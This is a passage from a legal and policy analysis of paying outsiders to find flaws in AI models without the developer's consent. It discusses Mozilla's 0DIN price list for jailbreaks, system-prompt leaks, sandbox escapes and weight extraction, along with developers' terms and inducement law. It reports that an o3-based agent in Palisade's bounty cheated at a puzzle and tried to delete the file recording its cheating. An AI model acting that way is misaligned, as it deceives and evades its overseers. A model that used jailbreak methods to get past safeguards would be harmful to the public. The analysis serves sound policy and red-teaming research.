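# Legal risks of running an AI safety bounty without the developer's consent

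## What an independent AI safety bounty is and who could sue whom

An AI safety bounty is a programme that pays members of the public for finding dangerous or unwanted behaviour in an AI system. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long paid outsiders to report software flaws through "bug bounties". The company sets a scope, which defines the systems hackers may test and how they may test them. A hacker who finds a flaw reports it with the steps to reproduce it, and the company checks the report and pays. Companies paid about $57 million in prizes through one bug bounty platform, HackerOne, in 2021, according to Patrick Levermore's 2023 report on AI safety bounties for the think tank Rethink Priorities.

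A security bounty typically pays for a way to access something the hacker should not be able to reach, such as another user's account or the company's private data. A safety bounty pays for examples of the model itself behaving badly, which participants can usually get by entering prompts through the same interface as other customers. Engineers can often patch a security bug, but many faults in a model's behaviour have to wait for a later version, which is one reason Levermore expected safety bounties to achieve less than bug bounties have.

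Developers now run some safety bounties, with limits. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public one alongside its security bounty. It covers, for example, planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Google also excluded jailbreaks from the bug bounty for its AI products because, as quoted by SecurityWeek, it considers a reward programme the wrong format for "content-related issues". OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks privately. Its biology programme, which OpenAI (2026) expanded in July, offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of dangerous questions. Only accepted applicants may take part, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

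One of the first safety bounties was the *ChatGPT Feedback Contest*, which OpenAI ran on its own product from 30 November to 31 December 2022. Under the official rules, registered users submitted problematic outputs through a feedback form, three OpenAI employees scored them, and up to twenty entrants won $500 each in OpenAI API credits. One researcher told Levermore that none of the roughly 1,500 entries taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mostly blamed how the company had set up the contest.

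Entrants to the contest gave up any claim against OpenAI arising from it and accepted California law. Those in the United States also accepted arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court. The rules contain no promise by OpenAI not to sue entrants, but it hardly needed to make one, because a company that has asked in writing for harmful outputs would struggle to persuade a court that the people who sent them had wronged it.

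An independent AI safety bounty is a contest or standing offer that pays people for finding flaws in an AI system, run by someone other than the developer and without the developer's consent. The developer is the company that makes the system and sets the conditions of its use. The organiser writes the rules, receives the submissions and pays the rewards. The participant tests the system in the hope of a reward. Mozilla's 0DIN programme, for instance, pays for flaws found in other companies' models.

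Palisade, an outside research group, ran a small bounty in August and September 2025 that shows how one can work. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine winners, who shared $3,750. Each participant sent a prompt, a description and a sealed software environment. Palisade then ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model inside that environment, had a language model screen the logs, and read the cases by hand. In the winning entry, the agent was told to solve a puzzle without programming. It wrote a program anyway, set off a cheating detector, and tried to delete the file that recorded the cheating. Palisade ran the agent itself, which matters legally because it made the organiser a user of the model as well.

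### The case for letting an outsider run it

Levermore compared several designs and ranked three by how much he thought they would reduce catastrophic risk. The top-ranked design was a programme in which an independent organisation or a government publishes thresholds for dangerous capability and pays anyone who gets a publicly available model to exceed them. He suggested prizes from $1,000 to $1 million and guessed that a trial would need about $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time. He ranked contests that developers run and judge themselves second, and invitations to trusted testers to examine private systems third.

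Levermore favors independent bounties partly because companies will search too little for flaws themselves. Safety is a public good, so most of the benefit of finding a flaw goes to people other than the company that pays for the search. Testers on a developer's payroll also have a conflict of interest, and a developer may keep what it learns to itself. When Levermore wrote, OpenAI had not published the entries to its contest. He worried that a bounty could even make the public less informed, because people who would otherwise have posted an alarming example online would submit it privately instead.

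He saw real drawbacks. An independent programme needs philanthropic money and more coordination, and its organiser is very unlikely to get participants deeper access than the public has. The programme can look adversarial and could damage the organiser's relations with developers. Participants looking for dangerous capabilities may also find them on live systems, where a successful phishing test reaches actual people. Sorting the entries also takes work. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), a survey of bounties for unfair model behaviour, found only five programmes. The difficulties it listed included the labour of checking claims and the false reports that very large rewards attract.

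Levermore preferred to have the developer's consent even for the design he rated highest. He advised organisers to approach developers first and go ahead alone only if the developers refused for reasons other than reasonable safety concerns. He also expected that organisers would have to coordinate with the labs to keep participants from losing their accounts, probably through a safe harbour, which is a promise that protects testers who follow stated conditions. He told anyone planning a bounty on another company's system to assess the legal risk independently, since his report was not legal advice. That is reasonable for a think tank, but it leaves the legal question open for his preferred design.

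### Why researchers want the testing and developers limit it

To open an account with an AI developer, a user accepts terms of service, which include a usage policy listing forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven major developers and found that these terms forbid much of the research that uncovers flaws, jailbreaks included. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced protected work repeatedly lost his account without warning or explanation. The paper also reports that people chose tamer topics or withheld results for fear of suspension. It acknowledges that its sample is imperfect because it covers people who went ahead with safety research and not those who stayed away. A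 later policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) makes the same complaint and asks policymakers to make a safe harbour a priority.

The evidence on lawsuits is thinner. Longpre and colleagues point to older suits and threats against security researchers, and to the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI made that argument to defend itself against a well-funded opponent, which is quite different from suing a volunteer tester.

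*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes what happens to people who try to report a flaw properly. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given steps for building a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the NDAs in private bounties, which can stop a tester from warning another company with the same weakness. They also explain that the NDAs are meant to keep a jailbreak from becoming public before the developer has fixed it, because someone may use it to do serious harm.

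Developers start from that danger. A request to break into a network looks much the same from a hired tester as from a thief. In a note on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic wrote that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. When a stranger runs the bounty, the developer knows neither. Publicity is also a risk, as Anthropic found in June 2026. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past the new model's safeguards, the US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the model off for everybody until 1 July. In Anthropic's own tests, weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company wants to work with its safety partners to find major jailbreaks first and fix them before criminals can use them.

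Developers also have a self-interested motive, since a bounty may turn up a fault that forces them to rebuild or withdraw a product. But the safety argument still holds, because even a developer that cared only about the public would want to know who was attacking its model and have time to repair it. The Amazon episode also supports the researchers, because outsiders found the bypass and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks it in more than 99% of cases.

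### Three parties and the ties between them

The terms of service are a contract between the developer and the participant, and the participant's access depends on it. Longpre and colleagues note that violating the usage policy breaches the terms, and that the developer can respond by closing the account or suing.

The contest rules govern the relationship between the organiser and participants. They can set who may enter, what testing is off limits, how entries are judged and who owns them. They can also include a release, like the one in OpenAI's contest, in which participants give up claims against the organiser. But they cannot waive the developer's rights, so a rule permitting jailbreaking has no force against the developer.

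The developer and the organiser often have no contract with each other. An organiser that only publishes rules, reads reports and sends money may never have accepted the developer's terms. If it opens an account to check whether a submission works, it accepts those terms, and the developer can then bring a claim over the organiser's own conduct. It is hard to award prizes only for real flaws without checking submissions, so an organiser that wants to stay outside the contract has to plan how the checking will be done.

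| Who might claim | Against whom | What connects them | What the claim might be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Participant | Terms of service | Breach of contract, unauthorised access |
| Developer | Organiser without an account | Usually nothing | Inducing or helping the participants' wrongs |
| Developer | Organiser with an account | Terms of service | Breach of contract as well |
| Participant | Organiser | Contest rules | Unpaid prize, or misleading assurances about the risk |
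| Organiser | Participant | Contest rules | Testing or publishing outside the rules |

People other than the organizer, the researchers and the developer can also bring claims, such as a user whose private data a test exposed. The state can also prosecute crimes, whether or not the developer asks it to.

### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrong. For example, a participant who sends a prompt that the usage policy forbids has broken their contract. Secondary liability is responsibility for another person's wrong because one induced it, helped with it or agreed to it. An organiser who offers $1,000 for that prompt may be secondarily liable even if they never used the model.

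How much involvement creates liability depends on the country and the area of law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains a recent ruling on this question in American copyright law. Cox, an internet provider, kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. It held that knowing some customers will infringe does not make a provider liable for contributory infringement. The provider must intend the infringement, and a claimant can show intent only if the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it.

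*Cox* offers an organiser little comfort. Cox sold a general service and promoted no illegal use of it, whereas a bounty's rules describe the conduct the organiser wants and offer money for it, which looks much more like inducement. But *Cox* is a copyright decision, and contract law and computer misuse law need not draw the line in the same place.

### Civil claims, criminal charges and authorisation

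Civil liability means that a private party can sue for money or for a court order to stop, as when a developer sues a participant for breaking the terms of service. Criminal liability means that the state can prosecute and a court can impose a fine or prison, for example if a participant breaks into another customer's account to win a prize. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorised computer access, can create both civil and criminal liability, because it carries criminal penalties and also lets some injured parties sue.

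Much of that law depends on authorisation, meaning permission to use a computer system. Computer misuse laws make access an offence when the user lacks permission or, in some cases, exceeds it. Participants have permission to send prompts from an ordinary account, but not to log in with a stolen password. The difficult case is a participant who uses a valid account for something the terms forbid. This is a breach of contract, but it may or may not also be unauthorised access, and Longpre and colleagues warn that the analysis for attacks on AI models is complicated.

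### What consent removes

Consent works because some of these claims belong to the developer, who can waive them. Longpre and colleagues drafted a model promise for developers that shows what such a waiver can cover in American law. The developer waives the terms that would forbid the research, treats the testing as authorised under the CFAA, and agrees not to sue under the part of copyright law that protects digital locks. These protections apply only while the tester follows the agreed rules, so a participant who enters a system outside the scope loses them.

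Longpre and colleagues say that a company's promise not to sue covers civil liability but not criminal liability, because the state decides whether to prosecute. This may be slightly overstated for unauthorised access. If the offence consists in lacking permission, a prosecutor will struggle to prove it when the computer's owner gave permission. The point holds fully for crimes that do not depend on permission. For example, some countries make it illegal to generate certain images for any purpose, and no developer can authorise a tester to do so.

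A developer also cannot consent on behalf of other companies or its own customers. An AI agent under test may use outside services that have their own terms, and for one class of these tests, OpenAI requires participants in its safety bounty to comply with the terms of any third party involved. Under the model promise, if someone else sues a tester who followed the rules, the developer agrees only to make it known that the research was done in good faith.

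## Mozilla's 0DIN: a bounty on other companies' models

Since 2024 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has paid outsiders for finding flaws in AI models that other companies built. On 10 June 2024, CyberMaterial reported the launch of the programme, called the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN). According to Mozilla's launch post, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, the programme was meant to fill a gap left by the bounties some AI companies already ran, which either covered the software around a model and not the model itself, or lasted only a short time.

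Nothing in 0DIN's published terms suggests that the developers agreed to any of this, so it is a working example of an independent bounty. Mozilla describes what it buys as security vulnerabilities, but they include jailbreaks, which OpenAI and Google exclude from their public bounties. In June 2026 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed twelve OpenAI products, nine from Anthropic, four from Google and three from Meta, plus others from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A companion page for applications, also called 0DIN's *Program Scope*, listed products such as the coding tool Cursor and OpenAI's Atlas browser in April. Together the two pages offered these rewards:

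| What the finder shows | Listed reward |
| --- | --- |
| A model's hidden instructions (its system prompt) | $100 |
| A jailbreak | $500 to $1,000 |
| An escape from the closed environment where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Harmful or misleading material planted in what a model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| A closed model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work | $15,000 |
| An application disclosing data it should not | $1,000 to $5,000 |
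| An application changing or deleting data it should not | $2,500 to $7,500 |
| An application running commands it should not | $5,000 to $15,000 |

0DIN does not accept jailbreaks about illicit substances for Anthropic's models, and for xAI's Grok it also refuses those that produce copyright violations. The same page has no such exclusions for OpenAI's or Google's models, so the exclusions may only reflect which findings Mozilla thinks are worth buying, rather than an effort to keep participants away from legally risky outputs.

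### How a finding becomes a sale

Mozilla last updated the terms of 0DIN on 2 October 2026. The terms set rewards at $500 to $15,000, depending on the impact, quality and timing of the report, and make every reward discretionary. The amounts on Mozilla's pages are not entirely consistent. The $100 reward for a system prompt is below the stated minimum, while 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* page puts the same finding in the $2,500 tier. A participant who sued for an unpaid reward would have trouble proving what Mozilla had promised.

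Mozilla recommends that a finder first send a short abstract that names the affected models and describes the flaw in general terms. Staff say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much the bounty might be, and the finder then decides whether to send the details. This protects the finder from giving the details away for nothing. It does much less to prevent legal trouble, because the finder has usually done the testing before writing the abstract.

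Once the full report arrives, Mozilla tries to validate it within two weeks, during which the finder must keep it confidential. If Mozilla and the finder then sign a contract, Mozilla commits to paying within 30 days, and the finder must keep the report confidential until the coordinated publication date. Mozilla tries to contact the developer only after the contract is signed. It sends an overview, and the developer can opt in to receive the full report. If there is no contract, the terms do not commit Mozilla to telling the developer anything, although the finder may do so after the two weeks.

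Mozilla's rules for publishing flaws differ between applications and models. If the maker of an application doesn't respond to three attempts at contact over two weeks, Mozilla publishes the flaw within 30 days. If the maker does respond, it gets up to 120 days to fix the flaw. Flaws in models have no deadline, and Mozilla publishes one once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

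This makes some sense, since a jailbreak can keep working long after a developer learns of it. But it also means a finder who sells one may have to stay silent for as long as Mozilla chooses. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page showed 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave objected to the confidentiality agreements in developers' private bounties for a similar reason, and the problem remains when an outsider runs the programme.

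To be paid, a finder must show government photo identification and complete a US tax form. Finders who are on a US sanctions list or in a sanctioned country cannot be paid. Minors need a parent's consent or some other way to qualify for payment. Finders can stay anonymous in public, but Mozilla knows who they are, so a developer that sued in the United States could ask the court to order Mozilla to disclose their names.

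Mozilla also excludes anyone who has a "business relationship" with the company whose product they report on. The clause is presumably meant for insiders and contractors, but read literally, it could exclude participants who pay the developer for a subscription, as many probably do.

### What the terms leave out

The terms give participants no permission from any developer, since Mozilla cannot grant it on a developer's behalf. They also contain no promise to defend a participant whom a developer sues or to pay that participant's costs, and they don't mention the developers' terms of service. The separate contract that a finder signs at the point of sale could add some protection, but a person deciding whether to start testing has only the published terms to consult.

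Mozilla gives the companies that buy 0DIN's findings legal protection that it doesn't give the people who produce them. The June 2025 version of 0DIN's *Master Services Agreement* covers customers who buy products such as a scanner that runs known attacks against the customer's own AI system. If someone sues a customer claiming that the service infringes a copyright or misuses a trade secret, Mozilla will defend the customer and pay the damages, up to $50,000 or three times what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Promises like this are common in software contracts, so this one doesn't prove that Mozilla expects such a claim.

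The same agreement forbids customers to use the service with AI models unless they own the models or have "explicit permission" to use them with it. Mozilla therefore makes its customers responsible for having permission to test a model, but the bounty terms don't mention such permission.

Mozilla handles this very differently when the products are its own. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* includes a legal safe harbour. Mozilla promises not to sue or threaten anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules. It treats their research as authorised under the CFAA and waives any of its own terms of service that would forbid the work. (Mozilla paused the part of this programme that covers its websites on 11 September 2026 and plans to reopen it in early 2027, according to Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* page.)

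In that safe harbour, Mozilla also warns testers that it "cannot authorize efforts on third-party products" and cannot guarantee that the companies behind those products won't take legal action against them. All of 0DIN's testing is on third-party products, yet its terms don't repeat the warning. When Mozilla introduced the safe harbour, it wrote in *Safe Harbor for Security Bug Bounty Participants* that even the potential for legal liability "might discourage important security research".

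Mozilla could copy the warning into 0DIN's terms at almost no cost. Promising to pay participants' legal bills would be harder, because it would cost money and a developer might cite the promise as evidence that Mozilla had encouraged people to break their contracts.

### Which clauses lower the risk and which raise it

Several of 0DIN's rules should make a lawsuit less likely. Finders may not exploit a flaw for their own gain, which separates them from criminals. Mozilla encourages them to use test accounts and avoid disrupting the service, which reduces the risk to other customers. Notifying the developer gives it a chance to fix the flaw, and withholding a jailbreak until it has mostly stopped working limits the harm from publishing it. A participant who followed these rules could make a decent case that they acted in good faith. That would not undo a breach of contract, but it could affect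 whether the developer sues.

However, 0DIN's wording on test accounts is weak. In its own bounty, Mozilla tells testers to use their best effort not to access user data, and to notify Mozilla and delete the data if they access it by accident. 0DIN's terms have no equivalent instruction, yet its applications page offers rewards for getting an application to disclose "user data from other sessions", alter content in other accounts, or take actions on third-party systems. Participants could demonstrate some of these flaws using two accounts of their own, but a careless participant could expose a stranger's data and then face a claim from the stranger as well as the developer.

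The $15,000 reward for a closed model's weights is probably the most legally risky item on the list. The terms describe this category as extracting "the intellectual property of a closed model" so that someone could replicate it. A developer suing over inducement normally has to show what the organiser wanted people to do, and Mozilla has named the developer's property in writing and offered its highest reward for taking it. A developer might also bring a trade-secret claim over anything a participant extracted. Mozilla could argue in its defence that the developer would want to know its weights could leak. But an organiser could learn nearly as much by paying for proof that a small part of a model is recoverable and telling participants to stop there.

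Validating submissions creates a legal risk for the organiser itself. Figueroa (2024) wrote in *0Din Portal Launch* that at least two members of the 0DIN team review each submission. The terms do not explain how, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Feed*, a subscription service built partly on the bounty's findings, includes reproducibility scores for individual models, and producing those scores requires running the prompts. Mozilla is also a customer of at least one developer in the programme, since 0DIN's *Privacy Notice* lists OpenAI among the companies it uses to provide its services. Mozilla has therefore probably accepted some version of OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI might have a direct contract claim against it. Whether running a finder's prompt could also count as unauthorised access depends on computer misuse law.

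Mozilla also sells the findings. Paid subscribers to the 0DIN feed get working prompts, the models' responses, and system prompts leaked from production models, grouped by vendor. Mozilla advertises "hundreds of days of early access" to reports that the public cannot see, and the 0DIN home page describes researchers' attacks as "the engine behind everything we sell". Selling the reports has a reasonable justification, because companies that build on these models can use them to defend themselves, and their fees presumably help pay for the rewards. But it makes Mozilla look less disinterested. A developer's lawyer would ask how much money Mozilla had made from the developer's confidential material, which would be a much easier question for a non-profit that published its results for free.

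### The Zero Day Initiative, an older buyer of other companies' flaws

In 0DIN's launch post, Mozilla traced the arrangement to iDefense, which began buying flaws in many vendors' products in 2002, and to the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which the security company TippingPoint started in 2005. ZDI now belongs to TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. Like 0DIN, ZDI checks researchers' identities. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor that responds normally 120 days to fix a flaw, and Mozilla chose the same period for applications.

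The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) is more cautious than 0DIN in some ways that matter legally. It tells vendors in its *Frequently asked questions* that it "does not encourage or promote the violation of licenses" or other restrictions on their products. It presents itself as a place for people who become aware of a flaw to report it. It sends the vendor the complete technical details, while 0DIN starts with an overview. ZDI's customers get software filters that block the attack, with only a generic description of the flaw until the details become public, whereas some of 0DIN's customers get the attack itself.

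Adding ZDI's sentence about licences to its own terms would help Mozilla less than it helps ZDI. A researcher can sometimes find a bug in a program while using it exactly as the licence allows, but finding a jailbreak is often the very act that the usage policy forbids. An organiser that pays for jailbreaks will therefore not be very convincing when it says it does not encourage people to break the rules.

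The two programmes also tend to differ in whose computers participants attack. A researcher can install a browser or an operating system on their own machine and attack it there. In submission advice from 2020, the Zero Day Initiative said it did not make offers on "live website" bugs. Its current FAQ includes cloud platforms, so the contrast is less sharp than it was. But most of the models on 0DIN's list run on the developer's servers, so participants have to send their attacks there. The exceptions are models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4. Participants can run these on their own machines, which removes most of the argument about access to the developer's systems, though the licence could still be a problem.

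### How developers have responded

A limited search found no lawsuit by a developer against Mozilla or anyone who took part in 0DIN. The search would not have found private warnings, closed accounts or confidential settlements, so it isn't evidence that developers never objected.

The public responses that turned up were mild. After 0DIN published a flaw in Google's Gemini in July 2025, Google described the technical protections it was building, Android Authority reported. Mozilla also says, in an advertisement for its subscriptions, that vendors use its reports to patch their systems. OpenAI responded similarly in 2023, when the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) reported a way around ChatGPT's restrictions. ZDI's advisory, *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023), records that OpenAI called the flaw out of scope for its own bounty and said it would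 pass the report to the right team. The advisory mentions no legal objection.

ZDI's longer history is encouraging too. Sabens (2019), in *Of ISOs and Attorneys*, wrote that she had handled about 3,500 disclosures for ZDI before a vendor's lawyers got involved. ZDI had sent five reports to an email address the vendor had abandoned, heard nothing, and published in September 2018. The vendor's lawyers then contacted Trend Micro's. The vendor said it had never seen the reports and the flaws were already fixed. ZDI tested the updates and found they fixed only one of the five. ZDI agreed with one complaint, that its page layout made its own safety advice look like a statement from the vendor, and changed the layout. The two sides settled without a lawsuit.

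The vendor complained about notice and publication, not about how researchers had found the bugs. 0DIN could face the same complaint. When it cannot find a security contact, it writes to standard addresses such as security@ and support@, and it can publish an application flaw if nobody answers. An organiser could reduce this risk by confirming that a person has received the report.

Sabens's record is good evidence that software vendors rarely fight a buyer who carefully reports flaws to them. It is weaker evidence about AI developers, because their terms often forbid the testing itself and their own servers receive the attacks.

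A developer also does not give permission by failing to sue. It may not know which of its users are working for a bounty. It may find the reports useful, think that suing Mozilla would look bad, or just close the accounts it notices. None of this stops it from suing over the next test, and many contracts make this explicit. Under Mozilla's own agreement with 0DIN customers, failing to insist on a term does not waive it.

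A participant could still argue that a developer that had accepted 0DIN's reports for years had in effect consented to the testing. A lawyer would need the correspondence between Mozilla and that developer to assess this argument. Even if the argument succeeded for 0DIN, it would do little to help a new organiser with no such history.

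## Developers' terms of service and the claim of inducing others to break them

A participant who jailbreaks a commercial AI model will usually break a contract with its developer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, forbid individual users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make its *Usage Policy* part of the contract, and that policy forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026.

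Some common testing practices also break OpenAI's terms. Users may not share an account, get around rate limits, or extract outputs "automatically or programmatically". The terms also forbid trying to discover a model's underlying components or helping anyone else do so, which would cover most attempts to win Mozilla's reward for a closed model's weights. OpenAI has separate business terms for its application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts to a model directly. A participant who wants to run thousands of prompts from a script should at least use the API instead of ChatGPT.

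Anthropic also forbids users from getting certain outputs from Claude, such as help designing or producing biological or chemical weapons. If the capability threshold in Levermore's preferred bounty concerned such weapons, a winning entry could break Anthropic's policy through both the jailbreak and the answer it produced.

Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs to Claude, including customers of cloud providers and people using other companies' products built on Claude. These indirect users may have a contract with Anthropic itself or only with the company in between, depending on the terms they accepted.

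A participant can break Anthropic's policy while attacking a different company's model. Anthropic forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", so someone who asks Claude to write jailbreaks for ChatGPT may lose both their Claude and ChatGPT accounts.

### Exceptions for research

OpenAI's terms have no exception for research. Anthropic allows some security research, but only as an exception to its ban on breaking into computer systems. The research must involve the tester's own systems, have the system owner's permission, or fall within "an authorized bug bounty program". Anthropic has not authorised an independent bounty on Claude, so the exception does not help participants. Anthropic also offers approved users looser safeguards for some cybersecurity and life sciences work, and participants who already have that approval should check whether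 it covers testing for a prize.

Google's wording is more lenient. In the December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, Google forbade users to get around safety filters but said it might make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where the benefit to the public outweighed the harm. But Google decides when to make an exception, so a participant can't count on one.

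Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The rule could affect a bounty if, for instance, a participant threatens a model over hundreds of messages to see whether it gives in. The rule itself has no exception for research, but Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, quotes the company as exempting "model testing and research" and aiming the rule at users who are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose".

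An announcement is not the contract, but a court could use it to interpret the word "needless", and Anthropic would look bad if it punished research it had said it would allow. A participant running this kind of test should write down the test's purpose beforehand and stop once they have the answer.

### Losing the account

The most likely consequence of breaking the terms is a suspended account. OpenAI may suspend users who break its terms or whose activity could cause harm, although they can appeal. Anthropic may act on suspicion of a violation alone. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Most of those users presumably had nothing to do with research, but a company that bans accounts on this scale probably can't look closely at each user's motives. A well-meaning participant who sends the same prompts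 as a criminal is therefore likely to be treated similarly.

Reid Southen was the artist whose Midjourney suspensions Longpre and colleagues described. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024 that simple prompts could get the image generator to reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen, and banned him again when he opened new accounts to continue the work. Marcus and Southen reported that the company had also changed its terms to warn that users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property could face legal action or a permanent ban. Midjourney was entitled to discourage copyright infringement, but the new clause also covered people who were only trying to show that infringement was possible.

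Under Anthropic's current policy, opening a new account to get around a ban is a separate violation, and so is giving a banned person access through someone else's account. An organiser should therefore tell participants to stop if a developer bans them, and should not lend them a replacement account.

### Being sued for breach

A developer can also sue for breach of contract. California law governs OpenAI's terms. In *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stated that a plaintiff suing under that law must show that there was a contract, that the plaintiff kept its own side of it or had an excuse, that the defendant broke it, and that the breach caused damage.

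A developer would usually find damage the hardest part of its claim to prove. One jailbreak costs it almost nothing in computing, and a court might think the developer should have fixed the flaw anyway. The developer would have a better claim against someone who ran up large computing costs or published a jailbreak that forced it to withdraw a product. The 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 suggests the losses from a withdrawal could be large. But Anthropic shut that model down because of a government order, so in a similar case the parties would argue about whether the tester or the government had caused the loss.

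OpenAI's terms require most disputes to go to arbitration after up to 60 days of informal negotiation. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account, and court cases must generally be brought in San Francisco. OpenAI can skip negotiation and arbitration to seek a court order stopping "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". A request for such an order may be a greater threat to a running bounty than a claim for money, because OpenAI would not have to put a figure on its losses. It would normally have to convince a judge that money could not repair the harm.

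These terms limit the liability of OpenAI and its partners, but not that of users. If OpenAI wrongly closes an account, the terms cap its liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. OpenAI has separate terms for people living in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so these clauses may not apply to participants there.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked a federal court in New York to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright suit, alleging that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. According to OpenAI, this took tens of thousands of attempts and involved prompts that violated its terms. In an independent bounty, too, one party pays and another sends the prompts. But OpenAI did not seek damages over the prompts.

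LinkedIn won a contract claim against hiQ Labs, which had copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers analyses of their staff. hiQ won early rulings on computer misuse, but in November 2022 the federal district court in San Francisco found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The next month hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop copying profiles.

The court found that hiQ had broken the agreement both through its own copying and through paid contractors who used false LinkedIn identities to check hiQ's data. That finding is a serious concern for an organiser that has its own account and pays people to break the same terms. However, hiQ hired its contractors to do a job and was running a business on LinkedIn's data, whereas a bounty participant chooses whether to take part and may never be paid.

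### When the organiser is liable for a participant's breach

An organiser without an account has made no promise to the developer, so the developer would have to base its claim on the participants' promises. California law has two closely related claims. Under the elements the district court listed for intentional interference with contract, the developer must show that it had a valid contract with someone else, that the organiser knew about the contract and acted intentionally to cause a breach or disruption, and that the breach or disruption happened and caused damage. Inducing breach of contract is slightly narrower because it requires an actual breach and unjustified or wrongful conduct by the organiser.

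The developer can easily prove that it had contracts with participants who opened accounts, but participants who run a downloadable model on their own machines are likely to have no contract with the developer other than the model's licence.

The organiser will also find it hard to deny knowing about the contracts. Developers publish their terms, and someone who has designed a contest around a model's safeguards has presumably read them. Deliberately not reading the terms would achieve little, because the developer could send the organiser a copy. If the organiser then kept the bounty open, it would know what it was encouraging.

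Whether the organiser intended a breach depends mostly on what it pays for. In *Quelimane v. Stewart Title* (1998), California's Supreme Court held that it is enough if the defendant knew that disruption of the contract was certain or substantially certain to follow, even if the defendant did not want the disruption for its own sake. An offer of $1,000 for a jailbreak of Claude probably meets this test, because Anthropic's policy explicitly forbids jailbreaking.

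Palisade's bounty looks much safer, because a participant can get an agent to cheat at a puzzle without bypassing any safeguard. Other organisers could similarly reduce their risk by paying for failures that appear in normal use and rejecting entries that needed a forbidden prompt. They could also tell participants to obey the developer's terms, but this will only help if participants who do so have a realistic chance of winning.

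The developer also has to show that the offer led to the breach. If a participant found a jailbreak before the bounty existed and submits it now, the organiser did not cause the original breach. But a standing offer with a price list gives people a reason to look for new flaws, and the developer may find in its logs that a participant began testing the day after the bounty opened. Even someone with an old jailbreak may run it again to prepare the report, which would be a new breach much more clearly linked to the reward.

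Damage is no easier to prove against an organiser, but small losses can add up. A developer that would never sue hundreds of volunteers over a few dollars each might sue the organisation that recruited them and claim for all the staff time it spent responding.

The organiser could argue in its defence that its conduct was justified because the public has a strong interest in knowing whether a widely used model will help someone make a weapon. The argument would be more convincing from an organiser that warned the developer early and published its findings for free than from one that sold working attacks. It would also be stronger if the developer had ignored earlier reports, as SpaceXAI appears to have done with Barton-Cooper's.

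In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that someone who interferes with a contract that a party can end at will is liable only if they did something independently wrongful, such as breaking a law. An organiser might argue that this rule protects it, because OpenAI's users can leave at any time. However, in *Ixchel*, a company had ended its contract, whereas a bounty gets users to break the terms while keeping their accounts. A California lawyer would have to judge whether the rule extends that far.

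The rules above are California law, but an organiser that never accepted OpenAI's terms has not agreed to be governed by it. It also cannot rely on the arbitration clause in those terms. OpenAI could sue it in open court, possibly in another state or country, and the parties might first have to argue about which law applies.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

The closest case to an independent bounty is probably *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that publishes critical reports about harmful content on social media. X, formerly Twitter, sued it in July 2023 over how it had collected the data for some of those reports.

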